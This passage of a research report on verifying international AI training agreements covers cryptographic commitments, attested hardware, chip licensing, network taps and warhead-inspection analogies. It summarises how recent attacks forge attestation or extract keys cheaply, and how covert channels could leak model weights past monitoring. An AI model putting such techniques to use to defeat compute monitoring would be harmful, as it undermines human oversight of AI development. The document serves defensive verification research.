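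The tokens restore the simulator's ability to rewind. In the ideal world, the simulator simulates the token's casing, so a corrupt party that makes a token has to hand its program to the simulator. The simulator can save the program's state, run it, return to the saved state and try a different input. It still can't rewind the environment, but Katz assumes that nobody can send a token instructions after handing it over, so the environment can't interfere. A real recipient can't rewind the token, because the token draws fresh random numbers for every run.

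Katz's protocol uses rewinding to create a trapdoor. Each party tosses coins with the other's token to produce two random group members, ĝ and ĥ. To seal a bit b, the committer uses the pair from its own token, picks random numbers r₁ and r₂, and publishes

g^r₁ h^r₂ and ĝ^r₁ ĥ^r₂ g^b

These two numbers normally hide b completely. But if ĝ = g^s and ĥ = h^s, they reveal b to anyone who knows s, because the second number is then the first raised to the power s, times g^b. With the earlier toy numbers (p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9) and s = 3, ĝ is 18 and ĥ is 16. A committer that seals the bit 1 with r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1 publishes 6 and 13. Anyone who knows s can calculate 6^3, which is 9 mod 23. The second number would be 9 if the bit were 0. It is 13, which is 9 × 4 mod 23, so the bit is 1.

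When the committer is corrupt, the simulator reruns the program in the committer's token until the coin toss gives a pair with a known s, which lets it extract the bit. To allow equivocation, the committer also makes an ordinary commitment and proves that either both commitments contain the same bit or the pair from the receiver's token has a hidden s. A real committer can prove only the first alternative. When the receiver is corrupt, the simulator reruns the receiver's token to create a pair with a hidden s, then proves the second alternative.

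The parties need to use the tokens only once and can then make any number of commitments. Each party can build its own token or buy one from a vendor of its choice, without the other's approval. Katz adds that an independent laboratory could show that a vendor's tokens are not tamper-proof, whereas nobody can show that whoever generated a reference string secretly kept its trapdoor.

Katz admits that his argument is meaningless if tamper-proof hardware doesn't exist, and that it may not exist. His model also assumes that whoever hands over a token knows its program, which is untrue of a company that buys sealed chips from a supplier. In *Composable security in the tamper-proof hardware model under minimal complexity*, Hazay, Polychroniadou and Venkitasubramaniam add that Katz's formulation does not fully capture tokens when many protocols run at once, and they rework it in the framework for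 globally shared setup.

### When only one side can make the hardware

Katz's protocol requires both parties to make tokens, but Moran and Segev's *David and Goliath Commitments* (2008) requires only the more powerful party, Goliath, to do so. Goliath might be a government dealing with a voter, or an insurance company dealing with a patient. The weaker party, David, only has to make sure that the token can't communicate with Goliath.

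Suppose Goliath wants to seal the bit 1. It has stored two random strings in the token, a = 1011 and b = 0110. It combines them into 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Because the sealed bit is 1, it flips every digit and sends David 0010. (For the bit 0, it would send 1101.) David gives the token a random challenge, say 1010. The token returns the digit of a wherever the challenge has a 1 and the digit of b wherever it has a 0, so the answer is 1110. David has seen only one of the two digits at each position, so he can't tell whether they differ and learns nothing about the sealed bit.

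Goliath opens the commitment by revealing a and b. To pretend that the bit was 0, it would have to change one digit in each of the four positions without changing a digit that David has seen. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 16, and each extra position halves that chance. The simulator can rewind the token and give it the opposite challenge, 0101. The two answers reveal both strings and therefore the bit.

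If the token could pass David's challenge back to Goliath, Goliath would know which digits it could safely change. For a fixed number of commitments, it is enough that David isolates the token and Goliath is confident that David can't open it, without assuming that any computational problem is hard. An unlimited number also requires a one-way function. David can make commitments with Goliath's token too, but he must open each commitment before using the token for another, because opening one may reveal something about other sealed values.

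Few firms can make advanced AI chips, so most governments and nearly all verifiers are in David's position. An American-designed chip in a Chinese data centre fits this setting fairly closely. China would have to make sure that the chip sends nothing to its maker, and the United States would have to make sure that nobody opens it. Moran and Segev's result is encouraging because David doesn't have to trust the design of Goliath's token.

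However, the token only answers a few short challenges, while a chip that reports on a training run has to observe the run and report it truthfully. The chip also has to exchange data with thousands of others, so it is much harder to isolate. The developer may even design the chips itself. Google designs chips for training its own models, so a regulator that relied on reports from those chips would be trusting hardware designed by the company under inspection.

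### Processors that share one maker's key

Commercial secure processors run a program in a protected area called an enclave and sign its output. Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017) studied what such processors make possible in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*. In their basic model, every processor in the world signs with the same manufacturer's key, so a signature proves that a genuine processor ran a certain program but doesn't identify the processor.

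If both parties have a trusted processor, they can compute any function of their private inputs with composable security. Two developers could learn whose training run was larger without learning anything else, which is impossible with composable security in the plain model. Each would enter the size of its run into its own enclave. The two enclaves would establish a shared secret key, exchange the encrypted sizes, and each return the result to its owner.

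If even one party lacks a processor, general composable computation is impossible without further setup. Suppose a regulator has a processor, but a developer that wants to commit to a figure does not. The simulator must extract the figure from a corrupt developer's messages. But an honest regulator receives the same messages and can use its processor just as the simulator can, so it could also extract the figure. If the developer has a processor, the protocol can require it to enter the figure there, where the simulator can read it.

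The shared key also affects deniability. A party without a processor can't produce a signed report, so any report it receives is evidence that someone with a processor took part. If everyone has a processor, a dishonest party could have used its own to sign the report, so the report doesn't prove to outsiders that anyone else took part.

Pass and colleagues' two-party protocol uses an enclave program with a deliberate back door, through which the owner can make the enclave sign any result. The simulator in the security proof needs this back door, and a party that uses it to cheat deceives only itself. But an outside inspector cannot rely on such a signature as evidence. The protocol also becomes insecure if each signature identifies the processor that made it. A verifier checking a training run usually wants reports that identify the chip and convince other people, so a scheme that provides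 them may lack the composable security that Pass and colleagues proved.

A single processor is enough for composable computation if the parties also have an augmented reference string, from which an authority can derive a personal key for each party. The string is enough even without a processor, but the amount of cryptography then grows at least in proportion to the program's running time. With one processor, the enclave does the long computation and the amount of cryptography stays fixed. Pass and colleagues suggest that the chip's manufacturer could be the authority, which would require everyone to trust the manufacturer even more.

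Trusted clocks help when neither party wants the other to see a result first. The two enclaves compute the result but withhold it, each set to release it after, say, 2^20 rounds. They then exchange messages, and each message halves the remaining wait. If one party stops the exchange and gets the result by round 64, the other gets it by round 128 at the latest. This works for any function, but only if both parties have a processor with a clock.

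Pass and colleagues also considered processors that leak everything in the enclave except the manufacturer's signing key. Composable commitments are still possible if both parties have such a processor. The signing key must therefore stay secret even if nothing else in the enclave does.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

In practice, manufacturers usually give each chip its own secret signing key. A verifier then follows a chain of signatures:

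1. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When a protected program starts, the chip's firmware records a hash of it, called the launch measurement.
3. The program generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the program's public key and the verifier's challenge.
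5. The verifier uses the manufacturer's public key to check the certificate, and the certified key to check the report. It then compares the measurement with the hash of the program it approved.

As *Understanding Attestation* explains, including the program's public key in the attestation lets the verifier open a secure channel to that program. The verifier can then send it questions and be confident that the approved code is answering, as long as every part of the chain of trust is sound.

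| Requirement | What could happen if it failed |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer certifies only genuine chips | Ordinary software could pose as a chip and sign anything |
| Nobody alters the hardware on its way to the data centre | A machine could arrive ready for cheating |
| The signing key never leaves the chip | Whoever had the key could sign reports about code that never ran |
| The firmware measures the program correctly | A program with a back door could pass as the approved one |
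| The approved program has no harmful flaws | A genuine report could vouch for a program that misleads the verifier |
| The report comes from the machine under inspection | A compliant machine elsewhere could answer for it |

The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with secure web connections. The protocol checks which software is running but not where, so an attacker can redirect a client to a compromised machine without the client detecting it. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects real systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

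An inspector who visits the data centre can check the hardware in person, but the reports still cover only declared chips.

### What the attacks broke

Cloud companies sell protected computing mainly on Intel and AMD processors. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while its TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated all three using either cheap equipment or no equipment.

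The first attacks in this series, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the equipment between $50 and $1,000. The Battering RAM team got AMD's secure processor to attest that a virtual machine with a back door was genuine. On 22 October 2025, Keysight noted that neither attack directly applied to the newer DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, Intel and AMD published their replies to TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5 servers.

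TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation signing keys from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use the stolen keys to compromise Nvidia's protection for AI chips and run AI workloads without any protection. An AI chip shares a server with an ordinary processor, so a verifier who needs both to be genuine can't rely on the AI chip's report alone.

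Two more attacks followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports on TDX with a device that uses $159 of parts and takes minutes to install. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that can also forge valid reports but needs no physical access.

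| Attack | Main result | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Read and changed protected memory on SGX; forged attestation on SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | Recovered SGX attestation keys | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Recovered attestation keys on DDR5 servers; undermined Nvidia's GPU protection | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Read a protected virtual machine's memory and forged attestation on TDX; also affected SGX and SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |
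| Mior (2026) | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation on SEV-SNP | None |

The manufacturers responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access. Intel (2025) said it would not register WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it had never promised that its memory encryption would protect against them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

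Leaving physical access out of the threat model may be tolerable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its buildings. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that protected computing is supposed to work even against the cloud provider, and they list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get access. With a training pledge, the developer under inspection usually controls the building and employs the technicians, so this threat model excludes physical access by the most likely attacker.

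Cost would not deter a large developer either. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, with eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. Parts for one DDRop device per server would cost about $200,000, or 0.2% of a $100 million training budget. Forging reports might take far fewer devices. If reports don't identify the chip that signed them, one stolen key could sign reports for any number of imaginary chips. Giving each chip its own certificate limits this, because a verifier can notice when one chip's key is used to sign reports for many chips.

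Intel recommended a stronger memory protection mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode blocks parts of DDRop, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the launch measurement of their own virtual machine while it was on. Intel also advised anyone relying on a platform to understand how its owner protects it physically. For AI pledges, physical protection could mean seals, cameras and surprise inspections. These would make it much harder to install a device unseen, but would not protect against a software attack like Mior.

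Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is adding protection to the back of the silicon to resist physical attacks. A verifier of training runs would need similar protection on AI chips and on the processors that control them.

### Licences and limits on AI chips

Attestation provides evidence, but some proposals also have the chip enforce a limit. In offline licensing, the chip stores a regulator's public key and counts the operations it performs. A licence is a signed message that names the chip and grants it an allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until someone loads a new licence. Licences can be loaded from a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

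If a regulator licensed 10,000 H100s for 10^21 operations each, which would take each chip about 29 days, the chips could perform at most 10^25 operations in total before they needed new licences. During a pause, the regulator could stop issuing licences that allow training, and cheating would be limited to the operations left on existing licences.

However, a simple counter doesn't distinguish training from inference, so a developer could save the allowance it requested for serving customers and spend it on a forbidden run. The regulator could make allowances small and renew them often, but a company that serves millions of users would still have a lot of compute to divert.

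Other usage limits restrict what chips can do together. For example, a chip could refuse fast connections to more than a fixed number of other chips. Developers could adapt by training with less communication, as they could if the cables between racks were cut. A limit built permanently into the silicon couldn't change in response.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to solve this problem. The design puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if someone tries to open it. The secure processor observes the AI chip's work and enforces rules, such as a compute cap or a requirement to run only approved code. The rules can change only if all the parties named in advance sign the update. Two rival states could each hold one of the required keys, so neither could alter the rules alone.

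The strongest argument for these mechanisms is that they work at sites nobody has found. Satellites would probably miss a site with 10,000 chips, but if those chips needed licences, they would stop working when the licences expired. Because few companies make advanced chips, a few design changes could also reach almost all new ones. And if a chip enforces a cap internally, the developer doesn't have to show inspectors its data or weights.

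The main weakness is that the chip spends years in the hands of someone who may want to defeat its protections. The effect of a successful attack depends on whether the attacker has to repeat it for every chip. If unlocking one chip took a skilled technician a day, 40 technicians would need 250 working days to unlock 10,000, and they might be noticed. A software flaw could unlock all 10,000 at once. Limits on existing chips have already failed. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reports unlocking the full performance of an Nvidia chip sold with restrictions. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences without attacking the chips.

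Purpose-built verification chips would also take time to develop. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate six to ten years, which would mean waiting until between 2032 and 2036. The roughly 20 million frontier AI chips already in use would not have the new hardware, and a state could buy or build more unrestricted chips in the meantime. Manufacturers could add simpler licences sooner through firmware updates, because recent data-centre chips already check that their firmware carries the maker's signature. But owners would have to install the update, and it would not fix any physical weaknesses the chips already have.

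A rival state might reject even a perfectly tamper-proof licensing chip, because whoever issues the licences could shut down the AI systems in that state's hospitals and banks as easily as a forbidden training run. Requiring both states to sign any change to the rules removes some of this power, but if each new licence also needs both signatures, either state can stop the other's computing by refusing to sign. Licences could instead renew automatically unless both states object, but a state caught cheating could then keep its chips running by not objecting.

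The rival would also have to believe that the chip contains no hidden way to receive commands or send out secrets. It could examine samples, but looking inside an advanced chip takes specialised equipment, and a clean sample doesn't prove that the other chips are the same. Tamper protection hinders honest inspectors as well as thieves. If the chip's owner can't change it, the verifier may therefore trust it more, but the owner may become more suspicious of it.

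## Can rivals check each other with no chip that both trust?

Two rivals who can't agree on a chip could each bring their own. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, describes a system designed for the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive another government. Each side relies only on processors from its own supply chain and treats the other side's as hostile. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones that contain no logic.

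The most important of these is the optical splitter. In its simplest form, a manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres, so that light entering through one leaves through both. An inspector can check the joint under a microscope. Nobody can check an advanced chip this way, because a manufacturer can hide a back door by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Another simple part is the one-way link, or data diode, which can have a laser but no detector at one end and a detector but no laser at the other.

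A splitter also comes close to providing broadcast, which three parties cannot build from private channels. If one fibre feeds both A and B, the sender can't easily tell them different things, because they get the same light. (It could still try a pulse so faint that one detector registers it and the other doesn't, so A and B should compare what they received.)

### One request through the system

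Cankaya follows a single request, such as a customer's question to a chatbot. The chips that answer it belong to a group of perhaps a few hundred, and everything the group sends or receives has to cross a monitored fibre.

1. The question and the reply cross the fibre among all the group's other traffic. The verifier's network tap hashes the stream in batches. It doesn't know where one request ends and the next begins.
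2. The tap sends the hashes out on a separate fibre, through a gateway that belongs to the developer. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and changes its timing, which removes any message the tap might have hidden in the light. Splitters let the developer compare the hashes with its own calculation, and let the tap check that the gateway changed nothing.
3. The developer stores the traffic and keeps a manifest that states what each range of hashes contains.
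4. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed-off evaluation room inside the developer's site. The developer supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the work.
5. Three small computer clusters in the room receive identical inputs. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the request, runs the model again and tests whether the work complied with the agreed rules.
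6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves through another gateway, and a splitter shows it to both sides. If nothing is wrong, the result may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The verifier's own device makes the commitments, so the developer can't omit anything that crossed the fibre, though it could leave an entry out of a sealed log.

Step 5 requires running a large model, which a simple device can't do. Cankaya's solution is to run it on an AI chip that the verifier doesn't trust. A small trusted device sends the chip the inputs and compares its result with the one the developer claimed. The chip is never told the claimed result, so a compromised chip could return a wrong result but couldn't fake a match.

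The traffic could also carry hidden messages, because internet packets contain fields that the sender can fill as it likes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an active warden, a device that overwrites these fields with random numbers. Whoever chose the numbers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them jointly through a coin-tossing protocol. Each side's device commits to a string, then both devices reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit.

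The impossibility theorem applies to this step, because two parties without setup cannot toss coins with composable security. If the commitments were malleable, the second device to commit could copy the first one's string with a few chosen bits flipped. The combined string would then have 1s only in those places, and could carry a message. The labelled hashes that protect two labs' sealed caps should prevent this too. A device could also refuse to open its commitment after seeing the result, so the two sides would have to limit refusals. But the devices prepare these numbers in advance and could run one toss at a time on an isolated link, where the ordinary guarantees may be enough.

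### Guards, known chips and no other way out

The system depends on physical security. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors monitor the servers for suspicious radio or acoustic signals. Inspectors examine random samples of the optical parts, in a laboratory if necessary. Seals help, but the design doesn't rely on them alone.

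The verifier must also know where the chips are, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave out of scope.

The third assumption is that the chips have no untapped link to the outside. A developer could try to send data out by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such channels below a kilobit a second than to close them completely. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a password would take less than a second.

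Even a perfect tap would let some hidden data through. A model's replies vary slightly when a verifier reruns them, and a developer could use that variation to encode about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way. At that rate, a developer could send out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. The remedy is to make reruns exact, which requires recording details such as how many requests the chips handled together.

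A tap on the outside link is meant to keep a secret model from leaving the cluster, but it doesn't stop a developer from training one inside. To check the training itself, the verifier would need to enclose the whole training cluster or tap the much faster links between chips. Those links carry so much data that Cankaya expects taps to record only random samples. The company Amodo is studying whether splitters work reliably at such speeds.

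No one has yet tested the complete design on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but a typical outside link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built wardens that reach that speed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Deterring a cheat instead of stopping every attempt

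A system with this many parts will have weaknesses. Cankaya argues that it doesn't have to stop every attempt to cheat, because a state that has signed an agreement wants to avoid getting caught.

The idea comes from Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary may break any rule of a protocol but would rather not cheat than get caught. Aumann and Lindell call a protocol secure with deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The definition doesn't include gains or penalties. Cankaya adds them with a simple rule, under which cheating is deterred when

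chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a secret training run is worth $2 billion to a developer, and getting caught would cost it $10 billion. If the chance of detection, ε, is above 20 per cent, the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If a developer that gets caught also loses the benefit of the run, the condition becomes 10ε > 2(1 − ε), which holds when ε is above about 17 per cent.

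Modest targets like these need few checks. If cheating makes 0.1 per cent of the records false, 224 random checks give a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, while a 95 per cent chance requires 2,995 checks. A developer that cheats ten times, with an independent 20 per cent chance of being caught each time, has an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

UC security is much stricter, because an attacker must have only a negligible chance of success even if it doesn't fear punishment. In one of Aumann and Lindell's definitions, a corrupt party may tell an imaginary trusted party that it wants to cheat. The trusted party gives it everyone's secret inputs, then announces the cheating with probability ε. To meet this definition, a real protocol only has to be as secure as this imaginary process.

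This makes protocols much cheaper. In Aumann and Lindell's construction, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With ℓ copies, and with each input bit divided into m random parts, the deterrence factor is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1 − m))

Three copies and three parts give ε = 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. For comparison, Aumann and Lindell cite a UC-secure protocol that needs a common reference string and, for all but small tasks, far more computation.

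Aumann and Lindell's composition theorems cover only protocols that run one after another, while a data centre's taps, coin tosses and evaluations would run at the same time. Cankaya adopts their view of the attacker but doesn't prove that the system meets their definition. The 20 per cent in the example is therefore an estimate that engineers would have to support by attacking the system themselves. A state could also rehearse its attacks on a secret replica and use only the ones that worked.

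Deterrence protects the developer's secrets less well than it protects the agreement, because a penalty can discourage a verifier from stealing secrets but can't undo a theft. The verifier's cluster in the evaluation room handles model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

### Was it a fault or a violation?

In an earlier version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties accuse another party only if it cheated. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) stresses that a party should not normally count as a cheat just because it stops. Real equipment makes both conditions hard to meet, because a cosmic ray that flips one bit can produce the same mismatch as a false record.

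Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which a check can fail:

- The developer can't supply the traffic behind a hash, or supplies traffic that doesn't match it. The developer has failed the check outright.
- The rerun gives a different result. Either the developer's account is false or something went wrong technically, so the two sides investigate.
- The three clusters disagree. No result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

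The developer fails if traffic is missing, even if a disk broke, because a more lenient rule would let a developer delete incriminating traffic and blame a disk failure. An honest developer therefore needs good backups.

The other two cases are harder. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose it screens one million, and hardware faults cause one mismatch in every 100,000. An honest developer would then have about ten mismatches a day. Two false records a day would be too few to notice, because the daily number of faults varies by about three. But over 100 days, the 200 false records would be noticeable, because the expected total of 1,000 faults varies by only about 32.

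The verifier may be able to show that something is wrong without knowing which mismatches were deliberate, but only if both sides have agreed on the normal fault rate. A developer could inflate that rate by causing extra faults while the two sides were measuring it, much as an operator could spoil a power-based detector by training during the recording session.

Both sides can also misuse faults. The developer's cluster could reject an unfavourable verdict, which would replace a clear finding with an unexplained disagreement. The verifier's cluster could deliberately cause a fault as a way to signal one bit about the developer's secrets, such as whether a model has more than a trillion weights. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if either side exceeds it, but doesn't specify what an investigation would involve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests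 starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty.

### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner must keep the design secret. Two electronic systems, CIVET and TRIS, measured an object's radiation and gave inspectors only a simple verdict. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

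*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way for inspectors to compare an object with a template without relying on trusted electronics for the measurement. The template is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into detectors filled with tiny droplets, which become visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

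The owner secretly preloads each detector with bubbles before the test. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300, 700 and 500 bubbles at three positions. The owner preloads 700, 300 and 500, so a genuine warhead brings every total to about 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets more neutrons through at the first position and adds 450 bubbles there, the total is 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is only about 32, so the inspector can tell that the extra 150 are not due to chance.

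The owner might preload one set of detectors to suit the fake. To guard against this, the owner has to prepare two sets before the inspector decides which goes with the template and which with the other object. An owner that tailored one set has an even chance of a mismatch each round, so its chance of escaping ten rounds with fresh detectors is 1 in 1,024. The preloads work as a physical commitment because the owner fixes them before knowing how the inspector will use them.

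Random variation in the counts could reveal something about the warhead's design, so the owner also randomizes the preloads to make the totals for a genuine warhead follow the same distribution whatever its design. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the design from them. Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, and a Princeton group demonstrated it in 2016 with metal cubes instead of warheads.

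Fisch, Freund and Naor, in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (2014), gave such methods a formal basis in the UC framework. They treated a physical measurement as an ideal functionality and asked whether a protocol that uses it reveals anything beyond the fact it is meant to prove. They applied this to neutron imaging and to comparing DNA profiles. Their approach is consistent with Canetti and Fischlin's theorem because a measurement that both sides trust is a form of setup. If a detector records something that the model of the apparatus leaves out, such as the time at which each bubble formed, the security proof doesn't cover that leak.

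In a 2015 follow-up, Fisch, Freund and Naor replaced specialised measurements with cheap circuits that the parties destroy after one use. Two parties can then compute any function of their physical inputs while leaking at most one extra bit. Cankaya's evaluation room has a similar leak, since each deliberate fault can reveal one bit, but a data centre can't destroy its evaluation computers after every check.

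Several ideas from warhead inspection carry over to AI. In both settings, the party under inspection fixes its evidence before the inspector makes a random choice, and the inspection reveals only a short verdict. Both also use simple physical parts for the step that both sides have to trust.

The warhead test's central trick does not carry over to AI training. Neutron counts add up in the detector without any computation, so a secret preload can cancel a secret design. A training step involves trillions of exact operations, and nobody knows of a physical measurement that would come out blank for every permitted step but not for a forbidden one, so some processor has to repeat the work or check a proof of it. A warhead is also a single object that inspectors can keep in a room, while a developer can copy a model in minutes. The two cases do share one limit, since testing one warhead cannot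 rule out others hidden elsewhere, just as a tap cannot rule out an undeclared cluster.

### A neutral building or six kinds of evidence

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose moving the evaluation to a neutral, mutually verified data centre. The parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard it together. The developer's chips or network equipment would produce commitments to the data they handled, and the developer would later send the encrypted data to the centre. Agreed programs there would check the data against the commitments and the rules, and neither side would see the other's secrets.

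A single shared building is easier to guard than an evaluation room in every data centre, but the developer's most valuable data would have to leave the developer's site. In Cankaya's design, that data never leaves, even in encrypted form. Cankaya acknowledges that each additional room is another place from which secrets could leak.

The neutral centre can get commitments from either of two sources. One is the security features already built into some AI chips, which would be quick to adopt but have weaknesses that recent attacks have exposed. The other is new network hardware similar to Cankaya's taps. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems that depend on different kinds of trust.

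*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes redundancy further, with six layers of evidence.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Wide margins of error |
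| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

Six independent layers that each caught a violation 20 per cent of the time would together catch it 74 per cent of the time. In practice the layers would tend to miss the same violations, since a small team that avoids whistleblowers would probably also prepare for interviews. The layers that rely on staff are the quickest to set up and need little new technology, but they may weaken as AI systems take over research work and fewer people know what a developer is doing.

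At each layer, the verifier has to check four things: whether the developer's declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether known clusters did any undeclared work, and whether there are hidden clusters. A developer that cheats will choose the violation that is easiest to hide. If the verifier would catch 95 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, a developer that uses a hidden cluster has an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection, even if the verifier adds more taps.

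Estimates suggest that equipment outside the chip could be in place sooner than new on-chip mechanisms. Harack and colleagues think that builders could design and install it in as little as several months, and that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. New on-chip mechanisms would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that ideal on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years just to develop, though less secure ones could be available in months.

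Costs are less certain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid that expense, but precise checks might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every AI chip. One device for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, or $1.2 billion for those four million chips. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of their network-based scheme as an open question.

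### Where the trust goes

Cankaya's design removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but it still relies on trusted hardware.

| Part of the system | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifier | The developer recalculates every hash |
| Outgoing gateway | Developer | The verifier's tap checks that nothing changed |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Either side can inspect them |
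| Evaluation clusters | Each side relies on its own | No result leaves unless the clusters agree |
| AI chips that rerun the work | Nobody | They never learn the claimed answer |
| Guards, cameras and sensors | Both | Mixed teams watch each other |

Each side still needs some processors of its own that it can trust. Cankaya would treat any processor as untrusted unless the party relying on it made it in its own country, which few countries can do. The taps don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so more countries could make them than could make AI chips. A country with no chip industry would still have to borrow an ally's devices and rely on that ally's judgement about who is cheating.

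In the terms of the impossibility theorem, the rivals have replaced one setup assumption with several. They assume that splitters copy light faithfully, that walls and guards prevent any other communication, and that three separately built clusters don't share a flaw. Like Moran and Segev's token protocol, the design depends on isolation, but here the thing to isolate is a building that uses megawatts of power and serves millions of customers.

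The exchange may still be worthwhile for rival states. Neither can check what is inside the other's chips, but both have long experience of guarding buildings and watching inspectors. They can also replace a splitter they doubt the same day, whereas a flaw built into millions of AI chips would remain until someone replaced the chips.

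## What makes a pledge about future training binding?

A developer could seal the sentence "we will train nothing new before July" in a commitment on 1 January, start a large run in March, and open the commitment in July. The opening would be valid and would prove that the developer made the pledge in January, but it wouldn't reveal the March run. Whether a developer keeps to a pause or a cap depends on choices it makes after sealing the pledge.

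Other arrangements can make breaking a pledge expensive or physically difficult. All of them need someone to detect a breach and someone to impose the penalty.

| Means | Who detects a breach | Who imposes the cost | What the parties must newly trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Regulators, auditors or whistleblowers | An agency or court | The state will enforce the law and not repeal it |
| Contract | The other party | A court or arbitrator | The other party will sue and won't waive its rights |
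| Forfeited deposit | An agreed reporter | Whoever holds the money | Nobody can bribe the reporter or the holder |
| Expiring licence | Inspectors looking for unlicensed runs | The issuer, by refusing to renew | The issuer won't abuse its power to refuse |
| Split keys | Keyholders who review each request | Keyholders, by withholding their shares | Too few will collude, and enough will stay available |
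| Reciprocal pledge | The rival | The rival, by resuming training | The rival will read the evidence correctly |

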